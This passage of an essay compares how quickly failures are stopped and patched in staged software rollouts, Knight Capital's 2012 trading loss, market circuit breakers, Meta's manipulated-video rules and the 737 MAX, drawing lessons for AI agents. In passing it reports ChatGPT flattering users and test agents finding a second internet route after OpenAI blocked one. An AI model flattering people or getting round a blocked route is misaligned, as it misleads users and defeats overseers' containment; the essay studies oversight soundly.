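| None | All machines | 8,500,000 | At once |
| 30 minutes | All machines | Up to 8,500,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 10 per cent | 850,000 | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 1 per cent | 85,000 | 4 hours |

Waiting 30 minutes between stages would prevent almost none of the damage here, because the last stage begins before anyone has acted on the first. Waiting two hours would prevent 99 per cent of it, but the last machines would be protected four hours later. The real figures would differ. Fewer crashes would produce fewer complaints, so the company might take longer to notice the problem unless it automatically checks whether machines stay in contact after an update.

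Crashes are also the easiest faults to see. OpenAI's small user trial did not reveal that the model flattered users, and a longer trial with the same measurements would probably have missed it too. For an agent that pays refunds, the first stage would need both software to check that the agent was still running and a person to compare its decisions with what the company intended, as the lender's auditors eventually did.

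Petrunov writes that patching software usually moves an update from a small test group to larger ones only if it meets set conditions. The default wait between groups in Action1's product is seven days. Three groups require two waits, or 14 days, which uses up the directive's middle deadline and misses the shortest one by 11 days. The operator can cut the waits to hours or minutes, but problems then have less time to appear. Two 12-hour waits would take one day, leaving two days of the three-day deadline for testing, approval and repairs.

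Qualys proposes patching employees' laptops and workstations automatically, and reserving staged rollouts for production servers and other critical systems. In support, it reports more than 40 million automatic patch installations in a year, of which customers reversed fewer than 0.1 per cent. That rate is low, amounting to at most about 40,000 reversals, but an average over many separate patches is a poor guide to the risk of a rare update that fails everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's single file disabled more than 200 times as many machines. Ordinary workstations can also be important, as airlines discovered when the computers at their check-in desks stopped working. Laptops could go through the stages too, with short waits, since the software can move a good patch from one group to the next without anyone's approval.

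## Automated trading: Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the use of automatic halts

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in a failure that lasted about 45 minutes, less than the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty file in 2024. Knight's trading program was ordinary software rather than an AI agent, but it acted through live accounts much faster than the firm's staff could follow. Exchanges have had to deal with this speed difference since the 1980s. They have people approve the conditions for a halt in advance and let a machine apply them.

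### Old code on the eighth server

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

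The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to track when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if activated. Knight's engineers also reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg when attached to an order. It was now supposed to switch on the new code.

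From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of the router's eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages gave no protection, presumably because orders carrying the marker did not arrive until the exchange's programme began.

On the morning of the failure, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails warning of an error, "Power Peg disabled", between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

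When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks:

4,000,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 89,000 trades a minute

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute

Over the 45 minutes, Knight averaged nearly 1,500 trades and $170,000 in losses a second. The loss per second is just the total divided by the time, since Knight lost the money on the shares it had accumulated and presumably took part of the loss after the trading stopped. At its average rate in the winter of 2025–26, the Grok account would have needed about two weeks to produce as many sexualised images as Knight made trades.

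### A rollback that spread the fault

Senior staff saw large positions building in an internal account as soon as the market opened. Detection therefore took little of the 45 minutes, and nearly all of the rest was patch delay. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

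The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is often the quickest safe repair, as it was for OpenAI when ChatGPT began flattering its users. But here the fault was in the old code, and incoming orders still carried the marker, so the seven working servers began to run Power Peg too.

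The old code had been harmless for years only because nothing activated it. Restoring an agent's earlier prompt carries a similar risk if the agent has gained new tools since, because the old instructions may permit actions the agent couldn't take when the prompt was written.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted trades even if no one understood them. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The decision would have been hard to improvise because the router normally handled at least one per cent of US share trading, so disconnecting it meant failing customers, and the engineers didn't yet know how bad the fault was. But at the average rate of loss, five minutes of discussion cost $51 million.

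Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion more, a total of more than 3,300 times the limit. At the average pace of trading, an automatic control set to that limit would have tripped in under a second.

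The firm knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much. It also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

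### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) already had a control of this kind for its futures market. Its most heavily traded share-index contract, the E-mini, tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Many traders leave stop orders with the exchange, to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When there are few buyers, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's software checks whether the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, about half a per cent, and if so it suspends trading for five seconds.

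On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered, in what is now called the flash crash. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to the US Senate by CME's chairman, describes the critical second. At 2:45:27 p.m. New York time, E-mini futures were trading just under 1,070, and sellers took the price down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more orders, which took it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where more stop orders were waiting, and CME's software then halted trading.

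Buyers were by then willing to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than one per cent of the number at the start of the day, according to the regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash*. Seven more sell orders of 150 contracts would have used up that demand. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report, reports that a large fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, well into the recovery.

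Duffy credits the pause with the turnaround. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and a single episode can't show whether prices would have recovered anyway. His best evidence is a comparison with individual stocks, which had no coordinated pause. Shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the futures stopped falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but other exchanges had not, and Duffy believes that sell orders moved to places with fewer buyers.

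Regulators were less sure than Duffy. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, records his explanation alongside the opposite view that the slowdowns drew in buyers and softened the fall. One of Duffy's own examples, the manufacturer 3M, also fits his explanation poorly, because its stock reached its low nearly five minutes before the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it.

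If Duffy is right about Accenture, stopping activity in one place can push it somewhere worse. OpenAI saw something similar in July 2026, when it blocked one route to the internet and its test agents found another.

A five-second pause gives trading programs enough time to place new orders, but it is too short for a committee to make a decision. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

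### Limits for single stocks and for the whole market

The exchanges soon gave individual stocks a pause of their own. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the regulator approved a trial version in June 2010, about a month after the crash. Its replacement, called limit up-limit down, can act within seconds because people agreed on its rules in advance, but reaching that agreement took much longer. Exchanges filed the plan in April 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), and the SEC approved it, again as a trial at first, on 31 May 2012, almost 25 months after the crash.

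Under this system, nobody can trade a stock outside a band around its recent price. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the width as 5 per cent for large companies' shares above $3, and 10 per cent for most others above that price. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, then according to the LULD Plan, buyers have 15 seconds to take the offers at that price or sellers to withdraw them. If neither happens, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five. The band blocks extreme trades immediately, which leaves 15 seconds to find out whether a full stop is necessary.

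Market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Each of the first two can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. Software calculates the three levels every morning and compares them with the index once a second.

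The 7 per cent threshold has tripped on four days since exchanges introduced it, all in March 2020 as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The times and falls below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and their industry advisers.

| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
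| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts also provide a rare measurement of how much slower people are than software, even when the people are ready. CME did not receive the automatic messages that stopped the stock exchanges, so its staff halted the related futures by hand when they heard the news on a conference call. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange had opened the call before the threshold was reached. CME's halts still came about a minute late, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime. At Knight's pace, a one-minute delay would have allowed 89,000 trades.

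Options exchanges automatically stopped trading when they received the halt messages, but they still had to cancel about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began.

Stop conditions can also go out of date. The early circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points, which was then a fall of about 5.4 per cent. By October the index had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5 per cent. On 27 October a fall of that size stopped the market for half an hour, though falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Later that afternoon the market reached a second threshold and closed for the day.

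In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the levels at 10, 20 and 30 per cent. These were too high to stop trading in the flash crash, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent, and the 10 per cent level did not apply after 2:30 in any case. The exchanges adopted the present levels in 2012. They have remained well above the falls on ordinary bad days, such as one in November 2026 when the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent as investors sold AI companies' shares (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*).

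### Whether halts calm a market or frighten it

The Working Group concluded that the four halts of March 2020 calmed the market and did no harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the index fell further after each halt, and volatility might have subsided without one. The group also consisted of exchanges and large trading firms judging their own system.

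*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* offers a stronger test of the same events with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Immediately after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that halts help stabilise the market overall.

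A publicly known threshold could also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. As prices approach it, traders may hurry to sell before trading stops, an idea called the magnet effect. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC pointed to evidence that selling in China intensified near a 7 per cent limit, and recommended raising the first US threshold to 10 per cent.

The Working Group rejected this advice after March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March and then rose, and that on 16 March it stopped less than a point short of the 13 per cent threshold. The only member who had also served on the subcommittee agreed. WFE, an association of exchanges, likewise found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts.

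These four halts are a poor test, however. Three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and one came after a single second, so traders had almost no time to react as the threshold approached. Traders also have less reason to rush before a 15-minute halt than before a closure for the day. In 1997 the exchanges came to suspect that selling after the first halt had increased partly because a second threshold, which would end trading, was near. The Working Group draws no conclusion about the present 20 per cent level, which has never been tested.

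South Korea has used automatic halts much more recently. Its exchange starts with a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes if the main index future falls at least 5 per cent and stays down for one minute (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). If the index itself falls 8 per cent, all trading stops for 20 minutes.

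By late July 2026, the exchange had used the sidecar 43 times that year on the KOSPI, its main market, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that shares often kept falling until the full circuit breaker tripped. That happened on 28 July (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026) and again the next day, in the eighth halt of the year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

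This suggests that a short pause helps more when buyers are only temporarily absent, as in May 2010, than when people are reacting to news, but it doesn't prove that the sidecar is useless. Investors who have changed their minds about the value of chip companies will still want to sell five minutes later.

### What carries over to AI agents

Automated trading resembles AI agents most strongly in its speed. Nobody can discuss whether to stop a system while it makes 1,500 trades a second, so the people in charge have to decide beforehand when it should stop. An agent's operator could approve limits on money paid, records deleted or messages sent, and let ordinary software enforce them. The US exchanges' software for market-wide halts is also tested four times a year, and regular tests would suit operators who have never tried their own stop button.

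Some trades and some of an AI agent's actions can be reversed. In May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the imaginary retailer can try to recover a mistaken refund. But Knight was left with enough of its trades to lose $460 million, and the theft of a password can't be undone.

The comparison between markets and AI agents is weakest on what to measure. A market has a price, which everyone can see and a machine can check every second. Most harm from agents has no equivalent measure. No single number would have shown that ChatGPT was flattering people or that the lender's agent was applying last month's policy. Even at Knight, prices were a less direct signal than the firm's own records, which showed 212 orders coming in and millions going out to the market. Operators would probably learn more by comparing what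 an agent was asked to do with how much it has done.

The amount of money paid out can also signal a problem, but only crudely. Suppose the retailer normally refunds $300,000 an hour, and its software stops refunds when the total runs 20 per cent above that. Each broken-cable mistake overpays a customer by $900. At a steady six mistakes an hour, the extra $5,400 is less than 2 per cent of the normal total, so the software never stops refunds. If customers spread the trick and the hourly number of mistakes doubles every 12 hours, the software stops refunds after about 42 hours and 1,050 overpayments, compared with about 6,500 over the full three days without a halt.

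Restarting an agent also differs from reopening a stock exchange. Exchanges can reopen after 15 minutes because the pause may fix the problem by giving buyers time to arrive, but a pause doesn't close a gap in an agent's rules. If a machine had disconnected Knight's router at 9:31 and reconnected it at 9:46, Power Peg would have resumed trading.

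## Content moderation: how Meta changed its rule on manipulated video

A social network has no measure like a share price that could trigger an automatic halt when a misleading video spreads, and people disagree about which videos a company should take down. In January 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a rule against certain faked videos. Critics described the rule's main gap that same month, but Meta did not replace the rule until mid-2024.

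### How a platform changes a rule

A rule change at a large platform passes through several departments. Policy staff write a draft and consult outside experts, while other departments check whether the company could enforce it. Once managers approve the text, the company writes instructions for its human reviewers, who need to make consistent decisions across many languages. Engineers retrain the classifiers that automatically screen posts and build any new feature the rule needs, such as a warning label. Enforcement starts after that, sometimes in stages.

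Meta has far fewer people to train on rules that require extra context, because it gives those rules only to specialised teams. The drawback is that ordinary reviewers can't act when they see a post that breaks one of them.

How hard a rule is to enforce also affects what it covers. Meta has said it limited its 2020 rule to videos with faked speech partly because they were the easiest to detect reliably.

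### A rule with three conditions

Meta, then called Facebook, published the rule on 6 January 2020 after discussions with 50 experts around the world, according to Forensic Magazine's *Facebook Announces Steps to Take on Deepfakes*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the text. Facebook would remove a video only if AI had produced it, it was likely to make someone think a person had said words they never said, and an average viewer would not notice the editing. Parody and satire were exempt. In a post quoted in Newcomb's *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game* (2020), a Facebook executive acknowledged that such videos were still rare.

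In 2019, someone edited a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem to slur her words. Facebook later said it had been too slow to limit the video's spread (BNN Bloomberg, 2020), but the new rule did not cover simple edits like this one. Critics argued that such edits made up most of the manipulated material on the platform (Resource Centre, *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media*, 2020).

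Facebook knowingly chose the narrow version of the rule in January 2020 and left other fakes to independent fact-checkers, who could have a warning placed on a post. The patch delay therefore arguably started in spring 2023, when the company itself began to reconsider the rule, though critics had identified the same problem more than three years earlier.

### The edited video of President Biden

In October 2022, Joe Biden voted with his adult granddaughter. He placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment his hand touched her so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. Posts with the clip went viral in January 2023, and in May another Facebook user posted it with a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile".

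A user who saw the May post reported it as hate speech. Meta's system closed the report without review. The user appealed, and a human reviewer left the post up. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta funds to review its decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations about rules.

The clip met none of the 2020 rule's conditions for removal. It was not made with AI, it showed Biden doing something rather than saying something, and the looping was obvious. On 5 February 2024, the Oversight Board therefore upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up, but called the rule "incoherent" (*Altered Video of President Biden*, 2024). It recommended that the rule cover audio as well as video, actions as well as speech, and all methods of editing. It also asked Meta to state which harms the rule was meant to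 prevent, and to label manipulated material instead of removing it when it broke no other rule.

The post had only about 30 views and no shares, so removing it would have achieved almost nothing. The Board chose the case to examine the rule, and noticed that Meta had published the rule in two places with different wording. One version had an apparent typo that reversed part of its meaning, so it banned videos likely to make people think AI had produced them. Correcting that sentence would have required little or no consultation.

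### From the Board's decision to the new rule

Meta has to answer the Board's recommendations publicly within 60 days. It replied on 5 April 2024, 60 days after the decision. Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden*, which contains the reply, gives most of the dates below. Where Meta named only a month or a season, the interval is a range.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020: Facebook announces the rule | Spring 2023: Meta starts to review it | A little over 3 years |
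| Spring 2023: the review starts | 5 February 2024: the Board's decision | 8 to 11 months |
| 5 February 2024: the decision | 5 April: Meta's answer | 60 days |
| 5 April: the answer | May: labels start | 26 to 56 days |
| 5 April: the answer | July: removals under the old rule end | 87 to 117 days |

The patch delay was 13 to 17 months from the start of Meta's review and about five months from the Board's decision. Meta's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* confirms that the labels began in the first half of 2024. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a European group that studies disinformation, repeated the July date in a summary dated 1 July.

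Consultation took up much of the review. Meta spoke to more than 120 organisations and experts in 34 countries. It also surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82 per cent of them wanted warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they didn't say. Meanwhile, Meta was working with other companies on technical standards for recognising such content. Meta has not published dates for the separate steps, so it is hard to tell how much time consultation added to the drafting and engineering.

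Meta made the last stage slow on purpose. It kept removing videos under the old rule until July so that people could first get used to declaring when their posts were AI-generated. Without this overlap, the old rule would have stopped covering some fakes before the new one worked.

The Board had urged Meta to hurry because of the many elections in 2024. The Board probably had more influence on what the new rule contained than on when work on it began, since Meta had already told the Board that it planned an update.

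Meta said it had fully implemented all three recommendations, but its new rule did not clearly close the gap that the Biden clip had exposed. The main label, "Made with AI", depended on technical markers associated with AI tools or on the user's declaration, and neither would identify a clip that somebody had looped by hand. Meta could also put a more prominent label on any digitally altered content that created "a particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter. That label could cover the clip, but only if someone at Meta judged the risk high enough.

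### The Board's two speeds

The Board's standard procedure has a target of 90 days. Facebook (2020) originally expected the Board to reach a decision, and the company to act on it, in about that time. In the Biden case, the Board considered 49 public comments, sent Meta eight written questions and commissioned outside research. A five-member panel prepared the decision, which a majority of the whole Board had to approve. The decision came eight to nine months after the post, including the time taken by the earlier report and appeals.

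In early 2023 the Oversight Board introduced an expedited procedure for urgent cases. Meta refers a case, the Board's co-chairs decide whether to accept it, and a panel rules between 48 hours and 30 days later. The panel doesn't take public comments and works with whatever information is available. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* notes that the Board's earlier bylaws had allowed expedited reviews, but that nobody had used them.

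An expedited decision settles only whether a particular post stays up. If the post exposes a gap in the rule, Meta's staff still have to patch that gap by writing and introducing a new rule.

### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Oversight Board's annual report for 2024 lists 317 recommendations since 2021. For 74 per cent of them, Meta had carried out the recommendation, was working on it, or described it as work it already did. The Board's five-year report of December 2025 gives a figure of 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations, which Social Media Today describes as the share that Meta has implemented. This figure may also include unfinished work, because it is so close to the earlier one. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that its public tracker separates changes that published information confirms from those that Meta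 reports without publishing any evidence.

A list that Meta published for the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by status. It gives a better idea of how fast Meta acts than these percentages, which don't measure speed.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy (the rules themselves) | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
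| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Of the 43 recommendations about rules, 34 (79 per cent) were still in progress. The list makes Meta look slower than it generally is, because it leaves out recommendations that the company closed in earlier periods. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). But it took more than four years to close one of the completed items, a request for figures on restricted accounts that came from the Board's May 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook.

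Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "complete" as full or partial implementation, in line with what Meta had promised. For each of the eight completed transparency recommendations, Meta had promised only partial implementation.

Part of the delay comes from Meta's planning. Meta says its teams have limited resources and schedule the Board's recommendations in half-year plans. A recommendation that arrives just after the teams settle a plan could wait almost six months for the next one. By these standards, Meta was quick to stop removing videos under the old rule five months after the Board's decision on the Biden clip.

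### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 rule relied on fact-checkers as well as labels. On 7 January 2025, about six months after the removals stopped, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company's moderation had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) notes that Meta gave no data on error rates. In April, more than three months after the announcement, the Board criticised the overhaul and made 17 recommendations.

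Meta extended its labels, now called "AI info", to video advertisements in the second half of 2025. In June 2026, the Oversight Board asked Meta to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes of themselves (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*).

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a decision of 17 September 2026, tested the labelling approach more directly. In November 2025, a Facebook user had posted a realistic video, apparently made with AI, that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland seeming to excuse rapes committed by refugees. She and another person reported it, and both appealed when Meta left it up, but no human reviewed it until the Board raised the case. Meta then concluded that the video broke no rule and didn't need an AI label. By then the video and the album it belonged to had received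 more than 5,000 views.

The 2020 rule would probably have required Meta to remove this video, since it apparently used AI to show a real person saying something they never said. Under the new rule, Meta left it up without a label, so the patch had caused a regression. The Board shares some responsibility because it had recommended ending such removals. But it had assumed that Meta would label the videos instead, and one group of members now argued for removing this one, partly because Meta applies so few labels.

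The Board ordered Meta to take the video down as hate speech. A majority thought that, judged as misinformation, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk" label. The decision came about ten months after the post, a slightly longer delay than in the Biden case. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Board ordered the removal of a second deepfake, of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations, including wider use of the high-risk label and more data on when Meta applies AI labels. Meta's response was due by 16 November.

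### Meta's standards for its own chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The document permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had deleted the passages about children after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month, so the deletion took at most two weeks. On 29 August, Meta said it was also training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance.

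### Whether a slow change is worth the wait

Meta could delete those passages quickly because hardly anyone would defend them. Rules on political video are harder, because removing too much silences satire and criticism, while removing too little lets people spread lies about candidates. Consultation can reveal objections that the company's staff would miss, and it gives users some reason to accept a decision they dislike.

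A hurried rule can also be hard to apply consistently. The Board advised Meta in 2024 not to extend the rule to photographs yet, because if Meta labelled only a small portion of the fakes, people might trust the rest. Meta included images in its labels anyway. By July, photographers were complaining that "Made with AI" appeared on real pictures they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The original label lasted only two months, even though it followed a year of review. More testing on ordinary photographs would probably have helped more than further consultation.

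The evidence that slow decisions last longer is mixed. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that the Board said Meta had made its January 2025 change to fact-checking "hastily", but by that November Meta was asking the Board how to extend the new system to other countries. The carefully prepared rule of 2024 had lost its American fact-checkers within months. How long a rule lasts seems to depend at least as much on whether the company's leaders still support it as on how long the staff spent preparing it.

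The argument for speed is that posts spread and fade long before a rule changes. Suppose the number of views a post has yet to receive halves every *h* days. The share still to come after *T* days is then

share of views still to come = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

| Time from posting to removal | Halving every day | Halving every week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 25% | 82% |
| 30 days | Practically none | 5% |
| 90 days | Practically none | 0.01% |

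These are only illustrations, and they make the Board look faster than it is, because its 48 hours begin only when it accepts a case. They suggest that an expedited decision can sometimes limit the harm from a post, but that a standard one nearly always comes too late. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Dawn that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster".

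A late patch is more useful when people keep using the gap. The imaginary retailer's agent overpays as many customers on the third day as on the first, and users kept requesting new edits from Grok after interest in the old images had faded. The Biden clip spread again four months after it first went viral. A new rule would have done little about the posts of January 2023, but it could have covered later copies and similar videos.

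When the clip first spread, fact-checkers rated many of the viral posts that contained it, so Meta could label those posts as a stopgap without changing its rule on manipulated video. Critics had complained in 2020 that fact-checking was too slow. It also missed copies, because fact-checkers rated each video together with its caption, and Meta's software did not extend the label to the same video under a different caption. Meta was cautious about matching the video alone because some people shared the clip to expose it as a fake. The Board proposed labeling every copy of the video simply as altered, which would be accurate whether the caption presented the clip as real or as fake.

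## Regulators: the Boeing 737 MAX and the 2026 AI incident-reporting rule

Meta took about five months to replace its rule on manipulated video after the Oversight Board criticised it, but government agencies usually take years. Lawyers call the delay between a new technology and the rules that cover it regulatory lag. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. An agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency skips a step. At the imaginary retailer's rate of six overpayments an hour, a four-year delay would result in about 210,000 overpayments.

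In an emergency, agencies can skip most of these steps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did so in November 2018 after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. It also estimated how dangerous the aircraft would be without a fix, and let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on one. A second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

### Nine days for a stopgap

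Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Investigators traced the dive to MCAS, a program that pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the wings are about to lose lift. MCAS was conventional software, but it moved the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. The gap in its rules was that it relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. When the sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

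On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. Airlines had to tell their pilots how to recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and switch off the motor that caused it. The directive did not mention MCAS by name. It was a stopgap, since Boeing still had to write the full software patch.

Written instructions were the only measure that could reach every crew within days, because the industry had very few simulators for practising the procedure. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* counts 34 full-motion 737 MAX simulators worldwide in January 2020. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots who flew 737s. Training them all at a rate of 20 a day, with no days off, would have taken 210 days.

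Boeing had helped create this shortage. It made avoiding simulator training a design objective, and in 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous 737. The committee estimated that this could cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing signed the contract seven years before the crash, so it explains the design better than the response in November 2018. But it meant that when a gap appeared, simulator training was the slowest remedy as well as the only one that would have let pilots rehearse.

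| From | To | Interval | Were US airlines flying the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018: Lion Air crash | 7 November: emergency directive | 9 days | Yes |
| 7 November: directive | 10 March 2019: Ethiopian Airlines crash | 123 days | Yes, under the stopgap |
| 10 March: second crash | 13 March: US grounding | 3 days | Yes |
| 13 March 2019: grounding | 18 November 2020: approval to return | 616 days | No |

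If the Lion Air crash counts as the discovery of the gap, the patch delay was 751 days.

### Fifteen accidents over the life of the fleet

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The House committee made the estimate public at a hearing a year later. In simplified form, the calculation was

expected accidents = flights × chance that the fault appears on a flight × chance that the crew cannot control it

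Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that the FAA had assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. On that assumption, MCAS would have to misfire on about 1,500 flights to cause 15 accidents.

The FAA did not consider 15 accidents acceptable. It took the figure to mean that Boeing had to change the software, and judged that the directive would keep the risk low enough until then. Some rough arithmetic shows why a few months could look tolerable. Suppose the fleet eventually grew to 4,800 aircraft and each flew for 30 years. The estimated rate would then be

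15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 accident per 9,600 aircraft-years

Only a few hundred 737 MAXs existed in the winter of 2018–19. If 350 were flying, they would have accumulated about 127 aircraft-years in the 132 days between the two crashes. Even without the directive, the chance of another accident in that time would have been about 1 in 75.

One crash isn't enough to refute odds of 1 in 75. The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in a hundred would lose control. If one in four did, the same 1,500 misfires would cause 375 accidents, and the chance of a crash within those 132 days would rise to more than one in four.

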